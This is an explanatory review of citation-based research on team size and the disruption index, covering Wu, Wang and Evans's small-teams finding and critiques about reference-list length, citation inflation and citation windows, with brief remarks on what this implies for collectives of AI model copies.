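# Team size, team composition and disruptive discovery: what citation data show and what they imply for AI research collectives

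## How citation data measure teams and disruption

The science of science is the study of research through the records it leaves, mainly papers, patents and the citations that link them. Researchers in the field have long asked whether large groups make a different kind of discovery from small ones. AI raises a new version of this question. If a research effort consisted of a million copies of one AI model, would it open new directions or only extend old ones, and can anyone answer that from records of human science?

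The most famous result from citation records, that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas, is increasingly disputed. Both sides use the same kind of data and score papers with the same formula or a close variant, so much of the dispute depends on what the data contain and how the formula behaves.

### The record of a paper

A bibliographic database keeps one record for each paper, which lists its authors and their institutions, the journal, the year, and the references, which are the earlier works the paper cites. A program can find a paper's later citations by searching the reference lists of all other papers. A paper's authors and references stay the same after publication, but citations keep arriving for decades, so anyone who counts them has to choose a citation window, the number of years after publication during which a citation counts. In this literature,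 team size is the number of authors on a paper or inventors on a patent.

For more than thirty years, the main source of citation records was the Web of Science, a subscription database that in-house experts curate. The preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) used a copy with 43.7 million papers from 15,188 journals and 615.7 million citations among them. That copy included only journal articles. Computer scientists publish much of their important work at conferences, so the data underrepresent their field, including AI research.

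Researchers have since moved much of this work to free alternatives. Microsoft ran a large catalogue, the Microsoft Academic Graph, until the end of 2021, and the open database OpenAlex grew out of it. SciSciNet is a version of these data that researchers at Northwestern University cleaned up for studies of science. Its first edition used Microsoft's data. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SciSciNet*, describe 134 million publications and 1.59 billion reference links, with team size and several other measures already calculated for each paper. The second edition uses OpenAlex, according to Northwestern CSSI's *About the Dataset*.

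Any measure that depends on reference lists can give the same paper a different score depending on when someone downloaded the data, because the databases change. OpenAlex rebuilt its whole system in November 2025 and announced 190 million new works and better references (OpenAlex, 2025). Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared journal articles from 2018 to 2024 in snapshots from before and after the rebuild and found more references in the later one.

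### The growth of teams

Teams have grown in almost every field. In the Web of Science, the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. The average number of inventors on a US patent rose from 1.7 in 1975 to 2.3 in 2000. The arts and humanities were the exception, with single authors still writing over 90% of papers.

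Expensive equipment does not fully explain the growth of teams. Mathematicians need no laboratory, yet the share of their papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Growth in the number of researchers also explains little. In science and engineering, a doubling of the number of researchers in a subfield was associated with an increase of only about 2% in its average team size.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a more general cause of team growth in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). He argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, so people study for longer and specialise more narrowly. Narrower specialists can do less alone, so they have to work in larger teams. Jones also concluded that the same burden slows economic growth. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop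 and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019), list specialisation among the causes that others had suggested, along with better communication technology and problems that need several disciplines at once. Jones's mechanism depends on how much one person can learn in a working life, a limit that may not apply to copies of a model, which all start with the same training.

Larger teams also get more citations. By 2000, a team-written paper in science and engineering received on average 2.1 times as many citations as a solo paper, up from 1.7 times in 1955, and was 6.3 times as likely to reach a thousand. But a citation count measures only how much later researchers use a paper, so a paper that founds a field can have the same count as one that completes a field.

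### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith built a measure for patents to separate those two cases in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017). Earlier management research had sorted new technologies into those that make an industry's skills obsolete and those that strengthen them. Funk and Owen-Smith wanted to measure the difference by degree instead of using two categories. Patents suited them because the US patent office requires inventors to cite the relevant earlier technology, and examiners check the list.

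They reason that if an invention makes its predecessors obsolete, later inventors will cite it and stop citing them. If it improves on its predecessors, later inventors will cite it along with them. The index therefore covers every later patent that cites the focal patent (the one under study), its predecessors, or both. Each later patent scores +1 if it cites the focal patent but no predecessor, −1 if it cites the focal patent and a predecessor, and 0 if it cites only predecessors. The index is the average of these scores. In one of their illustrations, three later patents cite the focal patent alone, two cite it with a predecessor and one cites only a predecessor, so the index is (3 − 2) / 6 = 0.17.

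Funk and Owen-Smith's index showed a difference that citation counts had hidden. Among patents from American universities, federal research funding and commercial ties were both associated with more citations. But the index showed that federal funding was associated with inventions that displaced earlier technology, while commercial ties were associated with inventions that reinforced it.

Funk and Owen-Smith called their measure the CD index. Wu, Wang and Evans were the first to apply it to scientific papers, as Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics*, record in their review, and most people now call it the disruption index, or D. The usual way to write it is

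D = (NF − NB) / (NF + NB + NR)

where, for a given focal paper:

- NF is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- NB is the number of later papers that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- NR is the number of later papers that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

Suppose a focal paper has 100 citations, 18 from papers that cite none of its references and 82 from papers that also cite at least one. Another 927 papers cite its references but not the focal paper. Its disruption score is D = (18 − 82) / (18 + 82 + 927) = −64 / 1027, or about −0.06. Researchers call papers that score above zero disruptive and those that score below zero developmental, so this one is mildly developmental.

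The score ranges from −1, when every later work in the count cites the paper along with its references, to 1, when every later work cites the paper and none of its references. It does not measure how much a paper is used, so a paper with ten citations can score the same as one with ten thousand. Funk and Owen-Smith also offered a weighted version that includes the amount of use.

"Disruptive" and "developmental" describe citation patterns, and a negative score does not mean a paper is poor. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) gives some well-known examples. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the landmark 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017. The 1995 paper that reported Bose-Einstein condensation in a gas of sodium atoms, for which Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize, scores −0.58 because later physicists nearly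 always cite it together with the earlier work it confirmed.

### Why most scores lie near zero

The human genome paper's disruption score of −0.017 is close to zero but still in the bottom 6% of all papers. A score of 0.21 is enough for the top 1%. Nearly all other papers score in a narrow range around zero.

The cause is NR, the number of papers that cite the focal paper's references but not the paper itself. In the worked example, 18 of the 100 papers that cite the focal paper cite none of its references and 82 cite at least one, so the score from these citers alone is (18 − 82) / 100 = −0.64. Adding the 927 papers in NR to the denominator shrinks the score about tenfold, to −0.06. This happens to nearly every paper, because nearly every paper cites something much more heavily cited than itself. Lin, Li and Wu split the formula into the score from a paper's citers alone and the shrinkage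 caused by heavily cited references, and measured each on 22 million papers with ten or more citations. The median score from citers alone was −0.2. The most cited reference typically had 119 times as many citations as the paper that cited it, which shrinks the score to about a hundredth of its size. Only about 1% of papers had more citations than their most cited reference. Across a wider set of 42 million papers, the median D was about −0.0001, and 62% of papers scored zero or below.

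Leibel and Bornmann point out that NR also has an odd effect on papers with negative scores. If the 927 papers in the example became 1,854, the score would move from −0.06 to −0.03, and the focal paper would look less developmental although nothing about its own citers had changed.

Scores are low even in the most prestigious journals. Bornmann, Ettl and Leibel (2024, *In search of innovative potential*) scored 8,560 papers that *Nature* and *Science* published between 2016 and 2020. They used a variant of the disruption index that counts a later paper in NB only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references. The highest score was 0.5, and only four papers reached 0.3. They took this as a reason to doubt the index, since one would expect more disruptive papers in those journals. Lin, Li and Wu instead read the low scores as a sign that papers rarely displace a famous predecessor.

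Because raw scores differ so little, many studies rank all papers by D and report percentiles. In the Web of Science data of Wu and colleagues, a paper with a score of exactly zero is at the 70th percentile. Percentiles make patterns visible, but they exaggerate small differences in the middle of the scale. In the data of Lin, Li and Wu, moving from the 50th to the 62nd percentile corresponds to a change in D of about 0.0001. A steep line on a percentile chart may therefore reflect a very small change in D, so readers need both percentiles and raw scores to judge the size of an effect.

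The score also changes over time because a paper and its references gain citations at different rates. Lin, Li and Wu think D can take ten years or more to settle. For that reason alone, studies that count only the first five years of citations may disagree with studies that set no cutoff.

### What author lists and citations leave out

An author list is a rough proxy for who did the work. Customs about who is listed differ between fields and have shifted over time, particularly in biomedicine and high-energy physics, where lists can be very long. The list also does not show how much each person did. GitHub does record each contributor's edits, so when Wu and colleagues extended their analysis to software projects there, they counted as team members only those who had made more than the average number. SciSciNet has no field for AI systems that did part of the work on a paper, so it would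 record a paper by two people and a thousand AI instances as the work of a team of two.

SciSciNet counts distinct author identifiers, but 23% of its author records give only a first initial, so a program has to guess which papers by "J. Smith" belong to the same person. These guesses matter most when a study compares the same person's papers in small and large teams. Wu and colleagues matched 3.9 million pairs of papers by author name to make this comparison. They could check 0.2 million of the pairs against Google Scholar profiles, and 92.5% of those matches were correct.

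Citations are an even looser proxy. The index assumes that researchers cite the work that influenced them, but Leibel and Bornmann point out that references leave out many of the sources that went into a paper, and that some companies have reasons not to cite all the earlier technology they know of. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) treats this as a problem of signal and noise, where the fewer of the citations reflect a real intellectual debt, the less a score means. Authors can also game the index by citing fewer or more obscure works, which makes it easier for a paper to look disruptive.

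Gaps in a citation database can produce falsely high disruption scores. Bornmann and colleagues give the example of a paper that cites only books. If the database does not index books, NB and NR are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Researchers therefore now leave out papers with too few references. SciSciNet has disruption scores only for publications with at least one reference and one citation, which make up 48.6 million of its 134 million publications. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), which reaches the opposite conclusion from Wu and colleagues, requires at least five references and keeps 47.1 million papers from OpenAlex.

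In patent data, the relationship between team size and disruption can depend on whose citations are counted. Since 2002, US patent data have separated the citations that applicants supply from those that examiners add. Applicants mostly cite the technology they built on, while examiners tend to add technology that competes with the invention. Wu and colleagues rightly used only the applicants' citations, about 53% of the total. When they computed the disruption index separately for each type of citation in 2009, disruption fell with team size using applicants' citations but rose with team size using examiners' citations.

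## The case that small teams disrupt and large teams develop

Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in February 2019 that small teams disrupt and large teams develop, based on an analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They started from the idea that large teams mostly solve problems a field already recognises, while small teams come up with new ones. As this idea predicts, they found that small-team work scores higher on the disruption index, takes longer to be cited and receives fewer citations overall.

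### Papers, patents and software

About 44 million of the works were papers from the Web of Science, 5 million were US patents and 16 million were projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*. Academics cite one another partly out of courtesy or habit, but inventors and programmers have other habits. This variety is the best feature of the design because a pattern that appears in all three records is harder to attribute to the habits of one group.

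Programmers do not write reference lists, so Wu and colleagues had to decide what would count as a citation between software projects. On GitHub a programmer can "fork" a project, which means copying its code to build on it. In their 2017 preprint, they counted project A as citing project B if a core member of A forked B between that person's first and last edits to A. The rule is loose, since the programmer may have forked B for a purpose unrelated to A. Because any core member's fork counts, a project with more core members has more chances to pick up references, which could by itself lower its score.

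The disruption results are based on far fewer than 65 million works, because a work needs at least one citation to get a score. The 2017 preprint gives the following numbers, and the last column shows how far disruption falls from teams of one to teams of fifty.

| Record | Works collected | Works with at least one citation or in the citation network | Fall in disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1954–2014 | 42 million | about 28 million | 70% |
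| Patents, 1976–2014 | 4.9 million | 1.29 million (from 2002 on) | 30% |
| GitHub projects, 2011–2014 | 16 million | 26,900 | 50% |

The network included only about one software project in 600, and 69% of those had the maximum disruption score of 1. The patent result depends on using applicants' citations rather than examiners'. So the case rests mainly on the evidence from papers.

### What changes as teams grow

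In all three records, average disruption falls with each added member while average citations rise. For papers, Times Higher Education's *Small research teams produce ‘riskier, more disruptive science’* (2019) gives the published drop as 70 percentage points between solo authors and teams of fifty. In the preprint, 98% of papers outside review journals have ten or fewer authors, so the range from one to ten matters most. The innovation researcher John Walsh noted in The Conversation that the effect already appears in that range.

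Wu and colleagues also compared how often teams of different sizes write the most cited and most disruptive papers. Solo authors are as likely as teams of five to write a hit, meaning a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive papers. Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* also reports the 72% figure. Teams of ten are 50% more likely than solo authors or teams of five to write a hit, but they rarely write a highly disruptive paper.

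Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations illustrate the difference, and they fall near opposite ends of the disruption index. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed self-organized criticality, the idea that many systems drift on their own into a critical state, where a small disturbance can set off an event of any size. Most later researchers who used the idea cited their paper and none of its references, because it opened a new problem for them to work on. The 1995 paper on Bose-Einstein condensation in sodium achieved in the laboratory what others had already described as possible, and physicists usually cite it along with its predecessors.

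Wu and colleagues also split papers into groups by number of citations and found that disruption falls more steeply with team size in the more highly cited groups. The pattern would matter much less for discovery if it existed only among papers that few people cite.

They checked the index against other judgements of what counts as disruptive. Nobel Prize-winning papers fell in the top 2% for disruption and review articles in the bottom 46%, according to The Scientist. The Nobel result is the stronger check, since the bottom 46% covers almost half of all papers. They also asked academics to name papers that had disrupted or developed their fields, and the answers broadly matched the index.

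In the preprint, the pattern appears in every period and in about 90% of disciplines. Wu and colleagues also examined 10,907 journals individually. Disruption fell as teams grew in 86% of them, and in 91% of those with more than 3,000 articles. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of conference proceedings in the Web of Science data, which is plausible, but they had no proceedings to test it. The journals also contain almost no large AI teams. In the subfield labelled "Artificial Intelligence", fewer than 1% of articles had more than six authors.

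### The same people in smaller and larger teams

Large teams may attract different people and take on different subjects than small teams. A single author can write a review article, but a massive experiment needs a community. A simple comparison of team sizes therefore mixes the effect of size with the effects of who is on the team and what they study.

Wu and colleagues dealt with the first problem by using author fixed effects, which compare each author's papers only with that author's other papers. The preprint's analysis covered 88,863 scientists with Google Scholar profiles and about 2 million of their papers. Each additional team member was associated with a drop in the disruption index of 0.00027 before this adjustment and 0.00018 after it. About two thirds of the effect therefore remained when the same person moved between smaller and larger teams. Both numbers are tiny because nearly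 all scores lie close to zero.

To account for subject matter, they trained a text model that turns each title and abstract into a list of 100 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Adding these numbers as controls reduced the drop to 0.00017, still more than 60% of the original figure. In the published paper, they extend the author comparison to 38 million authors and conclude in the abstract that most of the effect occurs at the level of the individual.

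Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, list thirteen such checks from the published study. For example, the pattern holds for both theoretical and methodological articles. It also holds after removing citations between papers that share an author, which make up about 10% of the total, and under each of five alternative definitions of the index.

The list omits the number of references in a paper, and Huang and Xie, among other critics, argue that longer reference lists in larger teams produce much of the pattern. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* by comparing papers with the same number of references. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were still more likely than solo authors to fall in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. This supports the claim that large teams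 develop, but it is weaker support for the claim that small teams disrupt, because the comparison did not cover the most disruptive papers.

### Why funded small teams look like large ones

One of the study's own results complicates the conclusion many people drew from it, that small teams should get more money. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues compared 2.7 million papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding with 2.2 million unfunded papers from the same journals and years. Small teams with grants from large government agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation, were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues describe these funded small teams as indistinguishable from large teams in the main text, but in the supplement they describe them as less disruptive than large teams with the same funders and much less disruptive than unfunded teams.

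Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may expect this and write safe ones, or a small team may feel bound to the plan it promised a funder. They did not test these explanations against each other. Evans blamed the selection process, telling Times Higher Education that it "does not value what small teams offer: risk".

The funding result also relies on papers that had only two to six years to collect citations, because the citation data end in 2014. Lin, Li and Wu argue that a citation window shorter than ten years makes small teams look less disruptive than they later turn out to be. If so, some of the missing small-team advantage might have appeared with time, although the unfunded papers in the comparison were just as young.

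Evans wants funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. If grants themselves make teams cautious, funders will also have to change how they choose projects and what they ask of the teams they fund.

### Why small teams might work differently

Wu and colleagues measured two differences in how small and large teams work. One is where the teams look for ideas, measured by the average age of each work's references and how many citations those references had. In papers, patents and software, small teams build on older and less popular work. The difference in age is modest. In a curve fitted to papers from 2010, the expected age of a reference is proportional to team size raised to the power −0.07, which makes a ten-person team's references about 15% younger than a solo author's. Wu and colleagues argue that a large team has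 more readers and so cannot know less about old work than a small one, which means it must be less inclined to use what it knows.

Papers by small teams also tend to be recognized later. The preprint measures this delay with a "sleeping beauty index", which is high when a paper goes almost uncited for years and then attracts a burst of attention, zero when its citations grow steadily, and negative when they come early and fade. Papers by one or two authors score on average four times as high as papers by ten.

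Five years after publication, disruptive papers are more likely than developmental ones to have only a single citation, and less likely to be among the 1% most cited. They become more likely to reach the top 1% only after about twenty years. Hiring committees and funders that judge disruptive papers after five years will therefore see many with few citations and miss most of the later successes.

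Lingfei Wu considers the search for older ideas the main reason small and large teams differ. But a paper that cites obscure work can get a high disruption score much more easily than one that cites a famous result. In his essay *Small Teams Think Deep*, Wu recalls realizing that if small teams were more disruptive, they must be building on older and less visible work, which the data then confirmed. Since this prediction followed from how the disruption index works, the finding does little to explain why small teams disrupt.

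*Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) measures how far a paper draws on references that do not cite one another. It finds that small teams use more of this independent knowledge, and that teams that prefer it produce more disruptive work whatever their size. If drawing on independent knowledge matters more than team size, a large team that read more widely might produce work as disruptive as a small one's. But this study also uses the disruption index as its outcome, so it has the same weakness.

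Explanations based on motives and organisation are conjecture. The preprint suggests that large teams need a steady stream of funding and success to "pay the bills", and that they have more reputation to lose if a project fails. Walsh similarly argues that small teams have less money and fewer careers at stake. Evans adds that members of a large team have to find common ground, and "the common denominator, when you have a lot of people, is yesterday's hits". The organisational psychologist Steve Kozlowski thinks the difficulty of coordinating many people also contributes.

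Some experiments on groups support parts of this. Under certain conditions, people in larger groups generate fewer ideas and reject outside views more often. But Wu and colleagues did not observe anyone's budget, meetings or motives. Walsh also points out that we cannot tell from their data whether small teams start with more unusual ideas or just change direction more easily when something unexpected happens.

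### Evidence that does not use the disruption index

Evidence from other measures is valuable because the claim could be true even if the disruption index were flawed. Lin and Wu (2023), in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, looked for new concepts in 88 million papers from 1800 to 2020 and almost 7 million US patents. They counted a paper as introducing a concept if its title was the first in the data to contain a particular label from Microsoft's catalogue of scientific topics, and a patent if it was the first to use a particular technology code. Larger teams were less likely to introduce a concept, although for papers the chance peaked at two authors rather than one.

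Lin and Wu's finding is weaker support than it looks. The correlation between team size and new concepts was −0.002 for papers and −0.03 for patents. Only 0.47% of papers introduce a concept, and correlations with such rare events are usually small, so a real difference is still possible. The larger problem is that a concept can be new only once, so early papers, which mostly had one or two authors, had the best chance of being first to use a label. This could produce a negative correlation even if team size had no effect, and Lin and Wu report no adjustment for year or field. Their study avoids the disruption formula, but Wu also co-wrote the earlier paper, so it is not an outside check on that work.

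Milojević's *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) offers more independent evidence, since it appeared four years before the *Nature* paper and used no citations. Milojević counted the different phrases in article titles, on the reasoning that papers covering many topics will use many different phrases. Each sample contained 10,000 title phrases, or roughly 3,000 articles, so that a larger literature would not score higher merely because it had more papers.

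In physics and astronomy, papers by single authors, pairs and small teams covered as wide a range of topics as the entire field. Papers by teams of ten covered 85% of that range, papers by teams of about sixty covered 60%, and physics papers with more than 100 authors covered 35%. In biomedicine, papers with three to five authors covered the widest range. Milojević's explanation is that theorists can work alone on any topic in physics, while biomedical researchers need a laboratory, and therefore a team, to study more than a limited range of questions.

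Milojević tested whether large teams cover topics that nobody else could by taking a sample of single-author physics papers and replacing some of them with papers by larger teams. If the larger teams had brought topics of their own, the number of different phrases should have risen. Instead, it fell immediately, whether the replacements came from teams of about 20, 60 or 500.

Her results show that large teams, taken together, cover fewer subjects, but not that a typical small-team paper starts anything new. An author can write about an unusual subject without changing what other researchers do. The number of separate projects may also explain part of the result, since 3,000 papers from very large physics collaborations probably come from far fewer projects than 3,000 single-author papers.

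Studies of topic choice and of text mostly support the same conclusion. *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly Than Physicists?* (2016) found that large teams generally favoured topics that many others were already working on, though this was not clearly so in biomedicine. The paper's tentative explanation is that biomedicine has many valuable projects that only large teams can carry out. *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026) compares the wording of a paper with that of its references and of the papers that cite it. It found that large collaborations tend to stay close to the work they build on, while small teams more easily lead later researchers away from it. This method does not use the disruption formula, but it does use citations to choose which texts to compare.

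### Whether a project's stage determines its team size

In a 2019 article in The Conversation, Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested that small and large teams may work on the same idea at different stages. A new and unconventional idea starts with a few people. If it survives their first tests, it attracts money and more researchers, who develop it. On this view, a project's stage determines its team size, and team size does not make the work disruptive or developmental.

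Some of the evidence for the original claim fits her account just as well. Wu and colleagues selected 2,640 highly cited papers by teams of three or fewer that had long gone unnoticed, and found that the share of these papers' citations coming from larger teams rose steadily. They call this a ripple effect, in which large teams take up what small teams began. But some of the rise would have happened anyway, because teams were growing throughout science. Papers with three or fewer authors fell from 91% of the total in 1954 to 37% in 2014.

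Some evidence suggests that projects also grow in this way. Milojević's *Principles of scientific research team formation and evolution* (2014) models large teams as small core teams that later gained members, and the model reproduces the distribution of team sizes over fifty years. Evans's favourite example of a conservative large team also fits this pattern. More than 1,000 authors signed the paper announcing the detection of gravitational waves, which he says was possibly "the most conservative experiment in history" because it tested a prediction that Einstein had made alone a century earlier. Nobody could have detected the waves alone, but the detection depended on Einstein's prediction.

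Comparing papers by the same author does not answer Galesic's objection, because those papers may come from different stages of an idea's development. A physicist may write a speculative paper with one colleague and later join a fifty-person project to test the idea, so the author and topic are the same for both papers. The controls for topic use a paper's title and abstract, which describe its subject but not how developed the idea is.

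Review articles are a better test, because a review does not have to grow through successive stages. Wu and colleagues found that reviews with several authors are substantially less disruptive than reviews with few. Project stage alone cannot easily explain this difference. But nearly all the reviews had four authors or fewer, so the finding does not cover large teams.

If size itself makes teams cautious, splitting a fifty-person project into ten teams of five should produce more disruptive research. If projects instead grow because their ideas have matured, splitting one would only make it harder to finish. Finding out which is true would require giving the same problem to teams of different sizes, chosen at random, and citation records contain no such experiment.

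## The objection that longer reference lists create the pattern

Large teams write longer reference lists than small teams, and the length of a paper's reference list affects its disruption score. Several critics argue that large teams' papers score lower mostly because they cite more, whatever effect those papers have on later research.

### How one more reference changes a score

The paper in the earlier example has NF = 18, NB = 82, NR = 927 and a score of about −0.06. If it had also cited a well-known methods paper that 2,000 other papers cite, those 2,000 papers would join NR, raising it to 2,927, and the score would be −64 / 3027, or about −0.02. The same 100 papers would still cite the focal paper and use it in the same way.

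Positive scores shrink in the same way. With the 18 and the 82 swapped, the paper would score 0.06, and the extra reference would cut that to 0.02. A long list therefore makes disruptive papers look less disruptive and developmental papers look less developmental. It cannot by itself turn a positive score into a negative one.

A longer list also makes it more likely that a later paper shares a reference with the focal paper. Suppose 6 of the 18 papers that cited none of the original references do cite the famous methods paper. They move from NF to NB, and the score falls even though their own reference lists have not changed.

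| Reference list of the focal paper | NF | NB | NR | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 18 | 82 | 927 | −0.062 |
| One added reference that 2,000 other papers cite | 18 | 82 | 2,927 | −0.021 |
| The same reference, which 6 of the 18 also cite | 12 | 88 | 2,927 | −0.025 |

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, rewrite the formula to separate the two effects:

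D = C / (1 + R)

C is the score calculated only from papers that cite the focal paper, (NF − NB) / (NF + NB). R is NR / (NF + NB), the number of papers citing only the references per paper citing the focal paper. In the example, C is −0.64, and the added reference raises R from 9.27 to 29.27. Because C always lies between −1 and 1 while R has no upper limit, the full score approaches zero as R grows.

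They then argue that R, the ratio of NR to NF + NB, should grow in proportion to the average length of reference lists. A later paper can cite the focal paper only once, but each entry in its reference list is another chance to cite one of the focal paper's references. NF + NB therefore grows with the number of papers published, while NR grows with the number of papers multiplied by the average length of their lists. Shortening the citation window does not prevent this, because it reduces both quantities in similar proportion.

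An extra reference to an obscure paper would barely change NR, but Petersen and his co-authors stress that a longer list is more likely to contain at least one very highly cited work.

Studies disagree about how strongly the length of a reference list affects real scores. Huang and Xie find that the average score falls steeply as lists grow, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays near zero. They find the same pattern in randomised citation networks, where one paper can displace another only by chance. Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 9.4 million journal articles with the same team size and found no consistent trend in D with list length. Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement, since Huang and Xie's 47 million works are not limited to journal articles, and editorials and comments often have short lists.

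### Teams and reference lists grew together

Petersen and his co-authors call the growth of the citation network "citation inflation". When researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists, citation counts rise without papers becoming more influential, much as prices rise when a government prints more money. In the Web of Science, the number of papers grew by about 3.3% a year and the average reference list by about 1.8%, so the number of citation links grew by about 5.1% a year and doubled every 13.6 years. In Microsoft's catalogue, the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s.

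The journal *Nature* has published roughly the same number of papers a year for sixty years, so it can be used to separate the effect of longer reference lists from that of publishing more papers. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the journal's average article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

Teams grew over the same decades, which can create a false relationship between team size and disruption. Suppose team size had no effect. Papers from the 1960s would still mostly have few authors, short reference lists and scores some way from zero, while papers from the 2000s would have more authors, longer lists and scores close to zero. Anyone who pooled the two groups would find that disruption falls as teams grow. Petersen and his co-authors suspect that any quantity that rose over time would show the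 same negative correlation with D.

They apply this argument to two papers that Wu and his co-authors often use as an illustration. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had two authors and 6 references, and the 2001 paper on the human genome had more than 200 authors and 452 references. The large gap between the two papers' scores reflects half a century of change in how scientists write papers, as well as any difference in what they contributed.

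Comparing papers from the same period removes part of this problem. The 2019 *Nature* study by Wu, Wang and Evans did so and still found the pattern in every period. But even within a single decade, larger teams cite more than small teams. Huang and Xie estimate that reference lists grow by about half a reference for each added author, so a team of ten would cite four or five more references than a solo author. Petersen and co-authors attribute this growth to larger teams writing longer papers and having more members who want to cite their own earlier work. Author fixed effects do not solve the problem either, since a scientist's reference lists probably grow when she joins a larger group.

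Whether researchers should control for the length of the reference list depends on why larger teams cite more. If a team of ten cites more because it builds on more earlier work, its long list is part of what makes its paper developmental, and controlling for length would also remove part of the effect of team size. If the extra references are there because the paper is longer or has more authors to please, researchers should control for length. Citation records do not show why an author added a reference, so researchers have to judge which explanation applies.

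To test whether longer reference lists alone could lower disruption scores, Petersen and his co-authors simulated two sets of ten citation networks over 150 artificial years, with the number of papers growing at the real rate. In one set, reference lists kept growing. In the other, they stopped growing after year 107, at 34 references per paper. Until then, the average score fell in both sets by about as much as in real data. Afterwards, it kept falling in the first set but began to rise in the second. The model did not include originality, so the fall came from the structure of the network. The simulation shows that citation inflation can produce a decline of the observed size, but other causes may also have contributed to the decline in real science.

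### A natural experiment in one journal

The journal *PNAS* allowed a cleaner test when it introduced PNAS Plus, an online-only format for longer articles, in 2011. Authors chose the format, and editors reviewed and ranked submissions the same way in both. Petersen and his co-authors compared the two formats among 18,644 research articles from 2011 to 2015, about one in eight of them in the longer format. The longer articles averaged 57 references and the regular articles 41. The two groups were nearly the same in team size and citations.

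They used the absolute value of D because longer lists should bring both positive and negative scores closer to zero. The longer articles did have slightly smaller absolute scores, and the difference in list length accounted for the whole gap. A paper with twice as many references had an absolute score about 0.003 smaller, in a sample with a standard deviation of 0.0065.

This is good evidence that longer lists shrink scores, but authors chose the format themselves, so the longer articles may have differed in ways that team size and citations do not capture. The test also ignores the sign of D, so it cannot show whether longer lists make papers look more developmental, and the objection to the team-size result depends on that effect.

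### Regressions that reverse the sign

Petersen and his co-authors used regression to test the team-size result directly. Their first model covered 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009 with one to ten authors. It estimated how D changes with team size when publication year, number of references and number of citations are held constant. Going from one to ten authors raised the expected score by about 0.01, while going from 5 to 50 references lowered it by about 0.06.

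Petersen and his co-authors fitted their second model to 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 in the 1,000 journals with the most papers. They dropped articles with fewer than 10 references, to exclude editorials and incomplete records, and measured each score against others from the same journal and year. Disruption rose slightly from teams of three to teams of 25. The gap between teams of two and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, which they do only roughly, a random paper by 25 authors would outscore a random paper by two authors about 52 or 53 times in 100. Petersen and his co-authors describe the effect as "at the level of noise" and say it should not guide policy on team size.

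They also note that Erin Leahey, Jina Lee and Russell Funk, one of the index's inventors, found no relationship between team size and disruption in a 2023 regression.

These models hold constant the number of citations a paper receives, which is open to question. Citations come after publication, larger teams tend to get more of them, and their total, NF + NB, is part of the formula for D. Comparing small-team and large-team papers that were cited equally often also answers a narrower question than the one Wu, Wang and Evans asked in 2019, which was how the typical papers of small and large teams differ.

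### Small teams need more time

Lin and colleagues replied in 2025 that the sign reversed because Petersen and his co-authors counted only citations from the first five years, while the 2019 study included all available citations. Five years is too short to capture the late recognition of small teams' papers.

For the test, they used the same data source, model, selection rules and statistical software as Petersen and his co-authors. They took 1.9 million papers from six publication years between 1995 and 2019 and counted citations up to 2020, so earlier papers had more time to be cited.

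| Publication year | Papers | Years of citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 226,358 | 25 |
| 2000 | 344,582 | 20 |
| 2010 | 536,463 | 10 |
| 2015 | 444,675 | 5 |
| 2017 | 271,496 | 3 |
| 2019 | 47,129 | 1 |

With five years of citations, disruption rose with team size, as Petersen and his co-authors had found. The relationship reversed at about ten years, and with 20 or 25 years of citations, larger teams scored lower. The more complex second model gave the same result for papers from 2015 and 2000.

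This is a strong reply because it changes only the window in the critics' model and still recovers the original result. But the papers with longer windows are also older, so the change of sign could reflect when they were published. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 with both a short and a long window, and found the same reversal. They call the longer window twenty years, but citation data that end in 2020 would allow only about fifteen for these papers, which is still well past the turning point.

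The reply also concedes that large teams score as more disruptive for the first several years after publication when list length, citations and year are held constant. Anyone who relies on recent papers will therefore find the opposite of the 2019 result.

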